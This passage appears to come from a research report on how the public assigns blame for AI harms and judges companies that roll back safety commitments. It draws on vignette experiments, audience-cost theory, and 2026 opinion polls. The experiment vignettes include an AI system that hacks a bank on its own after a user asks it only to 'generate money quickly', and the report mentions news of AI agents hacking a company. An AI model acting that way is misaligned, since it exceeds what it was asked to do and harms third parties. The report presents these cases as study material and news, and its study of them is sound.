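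In the competition version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get to market quickly and beat its competitors. A malicious user then told the AI to break into accounts at a particular bank. In the poor testing version, the developer had not done enough security testing to discover the problem. The user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and went grocery shopping, and the AI hacked the bank on its own. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

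| Who is blamed | Competition version | Poor testing version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. This is good news for anyone who hopes the public will hold companies responsible, but blame was easy to assign because, in the story, an investigation had uncovered exactly what the developer did wrong. After a real incident, people might know only that a chatbot had done something terrible.

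Of these experiments, the competition version is the closest to a company weakening safety because of its rivals. Participants blamed that developer about as much as the one that tested too little, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). This doesn't show whether competition reduces blame, because the two versions also differ in the developer's knowledge, the user's intentions and the AI's independence. If competition made people more lenient and the developer's knowledge made them harsher, the two effects could cancel out. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate difference. With about 80 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

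Participants rated the developer in the competition version as better able to foresee the outcome than the one in the poor testing version (80.8 versus 61.7 out of 100), but they didn't blame it more. This is somewhat at odds with Viscusi's finding that companies suffer for having analysed a risk. Participants may have seen insufficient testing as a fault in itself. An AI company that avoids looking for danger may therefore gain less than Viscusi's results suggest.

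The number of characters in a story also affects how people distribute blame. When the user's request was innocent, adding the developer reduced the user's average blame from 49.7 to 36.4 but hardly affected the AI's. When another experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell to 28.2. Real incidents often involve a developer, another company that builds a product on its model, a user and perhaps a regulator. Each might reduce the blame on the others, although no experiment has tested whether adding characters would reduce the developer's blame as it did the user's.

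Participants blamed people more than machines for the same behaviour. They gave an AI that obeyed a user's order to hack a bank a blame score of 47.5, but gave a man who obeyed the same order from an AI 87.1. This may be because participants thought the man could have refused.

#### What mock jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

Courts can't fine a chatbot, so any blame people would assign to the AI in a lawsuit has to fall on another party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an experiment on where that blame goes. Its 199 participants learned three legal tests of fault: whether a party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that failure, and whether the party could have foreseen the harm. Each participant then read two cases, such as one in which scammers used AI to fake a kidnapping, and divided the fault by percentage among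 the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that provides it).

About 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. The experimenters then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide it again. One participant first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer were responsible for whatever its system did, its share should have risen to 55%. Instead, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

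In 71 of the 97 cases (73%) in which a participant had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That figure overstates how protective people were of companies, because anyone who removes the AI and scales up the other shares in proportion will also give some of its share to the victim and the user. In the example, proportional scaling would raise the deployer's share from 40% to 40/85, or about 47%. The deployer received less than its proportional share in only 26 of 95 cases (27%). Most participants who blamed the AI were therefore not especially lenient toward the deployer, but they did not hold it responsible for everything its system did either.

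The same experiment suggests how a written safety commitment might affect blame. Participants also said which parties had an obligation to prevent the harm and which were able to prevent it. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, those with more of these two features received at least as much fault as those with fewer in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the percentages of fault they assigned were shuffled at random. A company that publishes a commitment to test for a danger has more or less admitted that it has both the obligation and the ability to prevent the harm. If it later withdraws the commitment, it could argue that it no longer has the obligation, but the public may think that it always had the obligation and merely stopped acknowledging it.

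The legal test of whether the harm would have happened anyway makes it harder to blame a rollback. Suppose a company drops a safeguard that would have stopped one in ten attacks of some kind. When an attack succeeds a year later, there is only about a 10% chance that the safeguard would have stopped it. Jurors who apply the test strictly may excuse the company every time, even though its decision let through about ten out of every hundred attacks.

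#### Warnings about catastrophe, and judgments of programmers

People might hold developers more responsible if they themselves took catastrophic risk more seriously. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although it was not the study's main question. In the study, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on severe dangers from AI. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for invented incidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

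The articles made participants less confident in safety testing and more negative about AI's effect on society. They hardly affected how high participants ranked the developer. The data were about 3.3 times as likely if the ranking did not change as if it did, which is moderate evidence for no change. But a ranking can't show whether participants blamed everyone more, since the order would stay the same. The incidents also differed before and after the reading, and none involved a company abandoning a safeguard.

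A safety policy is a decision made in advance about many later cases. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge such decisions more strictly than decisions made on the spot. In their experiment, 1,002 American adults read about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. Diverting the train would save them but kill one miner on a side track. Some participants judged a repairman at the scene, and others judged engineers who had programmed a robot to handle the situation. In two further versions, participants judged the robot itself, and only one of these versions mentioned that engineers had programmed it.

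| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants were noticeably less willing to let the engineers sacrifice a miner than to let the robot do it in the version that didn't mention engineers. The comparison between the engineers and the repairman is more relevant because both are human, but its result is less certain. The difference was about eight percentage points on each of two questions, right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance on one (p = 0.050) and just short of it on the other (p = 0.058).

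Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The engineers turn a tragic exception into a standing rule when they program the robot, and people may object to the rule more than to a single decision. Or people may object to leaving life-or-death decisions to a machine, whatever it decides. Only the first explanation would matter much for rollbacks. If it is right, people might judge a company more harshly for formally removing a safeguard than for skipping it once under pressure, even if the expected harm is the same. But the engineers were trying to save four people and stood to gain nothing, so their case is weak evidence of how people judge a company that gains from its decision.

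### The penalty for going back on a commitment

A company that rolls back a safeguard has gone back on a public commitment, unlike a company that never had the safeguard. Political scientists who study international crises use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by making a public commitment and then backing down, compared with never having made it. The idea matters to them because audience costs could make threats believable. If voters punish presidents for empty threats, a president who makes a threat in public probably means it.

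Audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down from a threat, are hard to measure in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid backing down. Tomz therefore used a survey experiment in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict from the beginning. In another, he threatened to use force against the invader and then did nothing. The outcome for the neighbour was the same, but more people disapproved of the president who had made the threat. Many said he had damaged the country's reputation by failing to keep his word.

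Kertzer and Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that this comparison combines two reasons for disapproval. Some people dislike inconsistency, but others never wanted the president to threaten force in the first place. To separate them, they added a version in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. Let S be the approval of a president who stays out, F of one who threatens and follows through, and B of one who threatens and backs down. Then

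S − B = (S − F) + (F − B)

The left side is the audience cost as Tomz measured it. On the right, S − F measures dislike of the forceful policy, and F − B measures the penalty for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

A similar problem arises with safety commitments. Suppose one company keeps a safeguard it promised, a second never promised or had it, and a third promised it and then dropped it. Their approval ratings are 70, 50 and 40 (these numbers are invented). The third company is 30 points below the first, but 20 of those points reflect the missing safeguard, because the second company is also 20 points below the first without having broken a promise. Only the other 10 are an audience cost, the penalty for breaking the promise. A poll that found a 30-point fall after a rollback would therefore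 not show that people care much about broken promises, since they may simply want the safeguard.

If people mainly punish inconsistency, companies will learn to promise little, and those that never made a safety commitment will escape criticism. But if people mainly care about the safeguard itself, companies that never had one should face almost as much criticism as those that dropped it.

Leaders can sometimes reduce the penalty by explaining themselves. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz found that a president who backed down lost less approval if he said that new information had changed his mind. This makes sense if people take inconsistency as a sign of incompetence or bad faith, because a competent leader should change course when the facts change. However, citizens may be more willing to trust a president about secret intelligence in a crisis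 than a company about its own product, particularly when the company's new information favours a cheaper policy.

Experiments on consumers suggest that inconsistency also hurts companies. In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) used reports of companies whose behaviour contradicted their statements about social responsibility. People thought a company was more hypocritical when they read its statement before the report of its behaviour than when they read the statement afterwards. A statement of good intentions can therefore backfire if the company doesn't live up to it. AI safety commitments always come before the rollback, which is the order that made companies seem more hypocritical.

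The wording of a commitment could also affect blame. It is harder to show that a company has broken a promise to "take safety seriously" than a promise to stop training a model at a specified level of danger. Replacing a number with a phrase such as "historical rates" also leaves critics with less to compare against the company's behaviour. Vague wording can therefore protect a company whether the harm it risks is abstract or concrete.

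### How people might react to different reasons for a rollback

These experiments support cautious predictions about how people would react to a company that gave profit, competition or new evidence as its reason for a rollback. All three predictions assume that people have heard about the rollback and believe the stated reason. Assuming they believe it is a strong assumption, because critics may accuse a company of opportunism whatever it says.

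Profit would probably attract more blame than any other motive for removing a safeguard. The chairman in Knobe's story cares only about profit, and Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that openly said it had removed a safeguard to make more money would combine the chairman's motive with a similar trade-off between money and safety. But neither experiment compared profit with another motive, so the prediction that profit would attract more blame than competition is based partly on common sense.

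It is much less clear how people would react to competition. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* discusses a psychological theory that people assign less blame when someone's behaviour seems compelled rather than freely chosen. People might therefore blame a company less if it can persuade them that it had no real choice. The company could also argue that a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, so its own restraint would save nobody. But people may see competition as a more respectable name for pursuing profit, and participants harshly judged the developer that released a dangerous system to beat its rivals. The evidence isn't good enough to say which reaction would dominate.

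A company that breaks a commitment should attract the least blame when it cites new evidence, if people find that evidence convincing. It might say, for example, that tests had shown a safeguard to be useless. This explanation excuses the inconsistency and also implies that the rollback adds little danger. Someone who accepts it will lower their estimate of p, the probability of harm, and may have nothing left to blame the company for. A drop in blame after such an explanation would therefore not show that people forgive broken commitments.

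Real explanations often mix these reasons. A company may say it has learned that its competitors won't adopt the same safeguard, which is new information about its rivals rather than about the danger. The research on presidents doesn't show whether that would count as a good reason. Companies also often give no reason. Zhu found that their own accounts of what changed leave out many of the changes that weakened their commitments. When an outsider discovers one, there may be no explanation on record, and critics can offer their own account of the motive.

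None of these experiments shows whether motive matters more for abstract or concrete harms. It may matter more for abstract harms because, without a victim to think about, people may have little to judge except the company's reasons. But people may also need a victim before they become angry enough to ask about those reasons, in which case motive would matter more for concrete harms. Deciding between these arguments would require an experiment that varied both motive and type of harm.

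### A direct test

In such an experiment, participants would read a vignette about an invented company that promised to have outside experts check every update to its medical chatbot, then dropped the promise. Each participant would see one of four versions, chosen at random, which combine two kinds of harm with two motives.

| | Profit | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete harm | 100 named patients at one clinic are at risk, and the company wants higher profits | The same patients are at risk, and a rival is about to launch without such checks |
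| Abstract harm | 100 unknown people among millions of users are at risk, and the company wants higher profits | The same unknown people are at risk, and a rival is about to launch without such checks |

In all four versions, independent experts would put the chance of the harm at 1%, and the harm would kill 100 people if it happened, so the expected toll would be one death. The harm would also happen within a year, and investigators could trace the deaths to the company's decision. Of the five differences between abstract and concrete harms listed earlier, only whether anyone can identify the victims would vary. Later experiments could vary timing or attribution in the same way.

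When describing the company's motives, the vignette should say that the 1% is in addition to any danger from the rival's product. If that product would kill the same people anyway, the rollback causes no extra deaths. The company should also stand to gain the same amount of money in both versions. Otherwise, participants might react to the size of the gain rather than the reason for seeking it.

Participants would rate how much blame the company deserves. They would also say how likely they thought the deaths were, how many people they thought might die, and whether they believed the company's reason. If participants blame the company less when the victims are unknown, these answers would help to separate discounting from disbelief. Researchers should not exclude everyone who rejected the 1% figure, because one version may produce more disbelief than another, and the remaining groups would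 then no longer be comparable.

The experiment would test the main effect of harm, which is the difference in blame between the concrete and abstract versions, averaged over both motives. This effect bears on whether people discount abstract harms. The experiment would also test the interaction, which is how much the effect of motive depends on the kind of harm. For example, people might blame profit 0.5 standard deviations more than competition when the victims are named, but only 0.2 more when they are unknown. The interaction would then be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 standard deviations.

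Interactions are harder to detect than main effects because an interaction is a difference between two differences. If each group has n people and blame has a standard deviation of 1, each group's average has a variance of 1/n. The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting four such averages, so its variance is 4/n and its standard error is √(4/n).

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For this, the effect has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. Setting 0.3 equal to 2.8 × √(4/n) and solving for n gives

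n = 4 × 2.8² / 0.3² ≈ 348

The experiment therefore needs about 348 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,400 in all. That is nearly nine times as many people as read about the two developers in the bank-hacking experiment. With the same 1,400 people, researchers could detect a main effect half as large, about 0.15 standard deviations. If the true interaction were also 0.15, they would need four times as many people, about 5,600.

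Some participants won't pay attention. Hou and colleagues excluded 9% of their responses because people failed a reading test. To allow for a similar loss, researchers would have to recruit about 1,540 people. They should check attention before participants see the vignette, so that the vignette can't affect who stays in the sample.

The company breaks a promise in all four groups, so the experiment couldn't measure an audience cost. That would require a fifth group, who read about a company that had no outside checks and had never promised any. Another group could read that new tests had shown the checks to be useless. Researchers could also give participants a small bonus and let them donate part of it to a campaign to restore the checks, to see whether those who blame the company most will give up any of it to change the company's decision.

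## What opinion surveys show about which AI harms worry people

Polls about AI harms can measure at least three things, and the results differ depending on which one they measure. By autumn 2026, large majorities of Americans were telling pollsters that they worried about AI, even that it might threaten human survival. Taken alone, those answers seem to refute the idea that the public neglects abstract harms.

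Concern is how worried people say they are once a pollster has raised the subject. It differs from how likely they think the harm is (p in the earlier formula) and from salience. A voter might say she is very worried that AI could end humanity, put the chance at 2%, and not mention AI when a pollster asks what the government should deal with first.

Concern is the closest of the three measures to w, the weight that would reveal discounting, but it also depends on how likely and how large people think the harm is.

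### Three national polls from September 2026

The polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked the company Hugging Face. This and other security breaches led Dario Amodei of Anthropic to promise to slow development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

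Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. It also reports that 86% supported requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this.

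The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, which allows a rough comparison between harms. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave that rating to protecting workers. The similar ratings suggest that people care about abstract harms as well as concrete ones. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so respondents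 were not simply calling every goal important.

The comparison has a weakness because some respondents may have taken "human control" to mean that a person should check a chatbot's decisions, which has little to do with extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate near him. He also mentioned killer robots, but his picture of them came from the film *Terminator*.

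Most of the 2,051 adults CBS News interviewed from 16 to 18 September were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*). They wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it. The survey's margin of error was 2.5 points.

### Misuse and AI acting on its own

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity," while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. The rest had no opinion or volunteered that neither would happen. CBS News found the same order, with an even larger share worried about humans using AI to cause harm.

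Quinnipiac's two options differ in who causes the harm. Both describe harm to humanity, and neither has a victim whom anyone could name in advance, so the result doesn't show that people worry more about concrete harms than abstract ones. People may think misuse is more likely because criminals already use AI, or they may find it more natural to blame a person than a machine, as participants did in some of the experiments described earlier. The first reason would affect p, and only the second might affect w.

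Many people who chose misuse were also concerned about AI threatening human survival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of adults chose misuse, and only 27% did not say they were concerned about survival. Even if everyone in that 27% chose misuse, the other 25% of adults who chose it were concerned about survival too. So at least nearly half of those who chose misuse were worried about both dangers, but more about misuse.

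### Jobs, privacy and people's own lives

Commentators often contrast extinction with "real" harms such as lost jobs and lost privacy. Balara (2026) reports on a Fox News poll published in April, in which voters said whether AI mostly hurts or helps several parts of life.

| Part of life | AI hurts | AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 63% | 13% |
| Job creation in the US | 56% | 21% |
| The national economy | 42% | 27% |
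| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% |
| The voter's own life | 30% | 26% |

Voters were much more negative about AI's effect on the country than about its effect on their own lives. Most thought it was hurting job creation, but fewer than a third thought it was hurting them personally. Personal experience would not produce such a gap, so their opinions must depend heavily on what they have heard or expect.

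For most people, then, job loss is also fairly abstract, because they expect it to happen to somebody but can't say to whom. It is still more likely than extinction, nearer in time and easier to picture. If voters react more strongly to a politician who talks about jobs than to one who talks about extinction, the lack of an identifiable victim may explain little of the difference.

### How likely people think the harms are

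Pollsters have asked about the likelihood of job losses and catastrophes in different ways. For jobs, they asked people to predict what will happen. In May, 65% of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI would decrease jobs, while 18% expected an increase. In the March edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 70% thought AI would cut jobs.

Pollsters who ask about catastrophe often ask what could happen rather than what people expect. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. But someone who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully agree that it could, without being terrified. The poll shows that most people don't think the idea is absurd, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is.

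The advocacy group Demand Progress asked adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by" developing biological and nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. In its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Because the question grouped these examples together, a yes could refer to an abstract harm, a concrete one or both.

In an older study that compared likelihoods more directly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) found that US voters rated existential risks from AI as more likely than experts did. This counts against the simplest version of the theory that people neglect abstract harms, in which ordinary people dismiss extinction because they can't picture it. It is also compatible with the finding mentioned earlier that people think existential risks less likely than present harms, because a voter may think extinction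 less likely than AI fraud but still more likely than an expert does.

The study is weaker evidence about discounting, because voters could be like the respondent in the earlier table who thought the accident was more likely than the others did but gave each expected death much less weight. The finding is also from 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026, and both groups may have changed their estimates since.

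### Whether people rank AI among the most important problems

In 2023, many AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans about the statement. Those who rejected it mainly said that other priorities were more pressing.

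Respondents who called something else "more pressing" may have had reasons other than discounting. They may think that extinction is unlikely, that there is plenty of time to prevent it, or that the government can do more about something else. The statement they were responding to was also about priorities, which may have encouraged them to answer in those terms. The explanation comes only from people who disagreed with the statement, so it doesn't show what everyone else thought.

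The Seismic Foundation surveyed people in five countries in 2025 and found that they worried about AI when asked but ranked it well behind other problems. If that is still true, politicians risk little by rolling back AI safety policy, because voters who disapprove will vote based on other issues.

AI has become more prominent in politics since then. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. But this question doesn't measure salience, because voters didn't have to compare AI with other issues. Someone who calls AI regulation extremely urgent might say the same about health care, housing and crime. AP-NORC's question has the same limitation, because people rated only priorities within AI policy.

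Candidates' behaviour is a better sign that salience has risen, because candidates have good reason to find out what voters care about. Claims Journal reports that AI had become a key issue before the midterm elections of November 2026, and that many candidates in both parties were running against its expansion. However, the article attributes AI's new importance to worries about jobs and data centres. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Electricity costs and water use were leading reasons for opposition in the March poll, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

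A higher electricity bill is a very concrete harm, and people know which data centre to blame for it. AI could therefore become a much more important political issue without voters becoming more interested in a company's policy on biological weapons. A politician could win the votes of people who are angry about AI by opposing a local data centre, and never take a position on safety commitments.

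Even an issue voters care about may not affect elections if they see no difference between the parties on it. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Labow also reports that only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but voters who disapprove and trust neither party have no obvious way to punish the government for it.

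These results don't show whether AI has moved up the list since the Seismic Foundation's survey, or how far. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask people the same question repeatedly, having them name or rank the most important problems. The 2025 finding is best treated as describing that year, before AI became a campaign issue.

### How wording changes the results

Small changes in a survey question can change the answers more than a year of news does. Texas Scorecard reports that 80% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI. At about the same time, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of words and asked them to select all that described their feelings about advances in AI. 47% selected "concerned" and 54% selected "cautious". Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much within days. People with mild doubts could answer "somewhat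 concerned" in Quinnipiac's poll, whereas YouGov's list gave them other words to choose, such as "cautious".

Support for stopping AI depends even more on the alternatives offered. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in AI development until companies could prove safety. A year later, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The news in between was alarming and gives no reason to think that support for a pause halved. More likely, many people want caution and will support a pause when a survey offers nothing milder.

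The treatment of undecided people matters too. In February, 63% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's 64% in September is almost identical, so one might conclude that the events of the summer changed nothing. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Leaving out the undecided gives

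Pew: 63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

AP-NORC: 64 / (64 + 27 + 8) ≈ 65%

Opinion seems to have become ten points less cautious after months of bad news, which is hard to believe. Some people who would have told Pew they weren't sure probably told AP-NORC the pace was about right. Neither comparison is good enough to show a trend.

### Polls by groups with a stake in the answer

Advocacy groups commission polls partly to persuade politicians, so they have a reason to choose questions that favour their cause. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that respondents, when made to choose between policies, preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, including no regulation and a ban. But the institute chose and worded the alternatives, and a rule looks better next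 to a proposal that few people like.

Polls by organisations with less at stake are the best check on these results. Quinnipiac's 86% for independent safety standards suggests that the institute did not manufacture the support it found. Demand Progress had an interest in a high figure but got a lower one than Quinnipiac. When it asked whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, 76% of adults said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Excluding the unsure, about 86% said yes. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for making companies disclose their safety tests, but the four answers it reports do not include "unsure".

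Advocacy groups are right that safety rules are popular. Who sponsors a survey matters more for more specific claims, such as that voters prefer one kind of rule to another or want a pause rather than a slowdown, because those results depend on the answer options the sponsor writes.

As an AI company, Anthropic also has a stake, and it has surveyed about 52,000 Americans, many times more than an ordinary national poll. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is at most about 98/√n percentage points, or 2.8 points for 1,202 people and 0.4 points for 52,000. (Quinnipiac's published margin is larger, 3.5 points, because real samples need adjusting to match the population.) A sample as large as Anthropic's lets researchers study small groups, such as the residents of one state, but it reduces only random error. If a question leads people toward an answer, or if people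 who like AI are more willing to take part, the results will be biased however many people respond.

### Why support for a rule does not predict anger at its withdrawal

Quinnipiac's 86% comes from a question about a general requirement for all AI developers, so it is not a reliable forecast of how many people would object if one company dropped a safety standard. They would be reacting to a particular decision, and the company would usually give a reason for it if the public noticed.

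The question mentioned one drawback, slower development. A company might instead say its safeguard was helping a Chinese competitor. In the same poll, 81% said safety should come before innovation, but 69% also thought it important for the US to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal points out that these answers don't show which goal people would put first. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But both options were general goals, and people may answer differently about a specific safeguard they have never heard of, especially if an expert says it is useless.

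Political loyalty may also change people's minds. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. By late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. The polls used different questions and samples, so part of the change may not be real. Still, a Republican who supports safety standards in principle could accept their withdrawal by a president of his own party.

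Many rollbacks also leave some rule in place. A company that replaces a numerical limit with a vague phrase can still claim to have safety standards, and most of the 86% may never learn what changed. Mild supporters are unlikely to look into it. In Verasight's survey, 55% strongly supported disclosing safety tests and 34% supported it less strongly.

People could also object to a rollback more strongly than their support for the rule suggests. The experiments on audience costs found that people may dislike a broken commitment as well as the resulting policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many might reject a company's explanation for the rollback without considering it. Support for a rule could therefore overstate or understate opposition to withdrawing it.

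Gallup's research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, comes closer to measuring opinion on rollbacks. It found that Americans want their country to advance in AI but give priority to "maintaining rules for AI safety and data security". Support for maintaining rules is better evidence of how people view rollbacks than support for a new rule. But these rules could cover anything from leaked medical records to loss of control over AI, and Gallup's summary doesn't separate these concerns.

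The least popular policy in a survey by the AI Policy Institute was a federal law that would override state AI laws, cancelling some existing protections. The institute opposes weak regulation, so its wording may be biased, but the result suggests that voters want to keep existing safety rules as well as add new ones. However, state AI laws cover deepfakes and chatbots for children as well as catastrophic risks, and voters may have wanted to keep them mainly because they protect children.

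## How framing changes what the public thinks and supports

Framing means presenting an issue through one aspect rather than another, such as jobs rather than extinction. If a company stops testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, critics have to choose a frame. They could talk about human survival or about a broken promise, and both would be accurate. The company might talk about medical research that the tests were holding up.

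Two ways of testing messages seem to give conflicting results about extinction. In survey experiments, which some researchers use to study framing, reading about extinction makes people take the danger more seriously. Campaigners often show people several messages about AI and ask which is most persuasive, and in these comparisons extinction comes last.

### The distraction hypothesis

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of extinction draws concern away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) name several supporters of this hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* in 2023 to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised made a similar case. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had raised the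 related worry that misguided fears about AI might divert resources from better uses.

"Distraction" can mean several things. A reader might worry less about biased hiring software after reading about extinction. An editor might put a doomsday warning on the front page instead of a wrongful arrest. A legislature might use its only free month on a bill about future systems. One of these claims could easily be true while another is false. A front page has limited space, so one story pushes out another, but an article about extinction can leave a reader more worried about both extinction and biased software.

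If the claim about readers were true, people who might otherwise oppose safeguard rollbacks together would become rivals. A campaign against weaker testing of AI models for biological weapons risks would reduce support for a campaign about chatbots and teenagers, even if the same company had loosened both safeguards.

### Three experiments with extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about readers in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly in advance so that they couldn't change their predictions after seeing the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

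In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

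The table gives the effects of reading the extinction headlines, in points on each scale.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
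| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

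The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, three or four would probably look significant even if the headlines had no effect on anyone. The adjustment raises each p-value to allow for this, sometimes by a lot. In the second experiment, for example, the p-value for the rise in the perceived likelihood of immediate harm goes from 0.03 to 0.37.

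The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the effects on how capable AI seemed of causing those harms would be negative. Six of the seven effects are positive, although only one of those six is statistically significant after adjustment. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of immediate harm.

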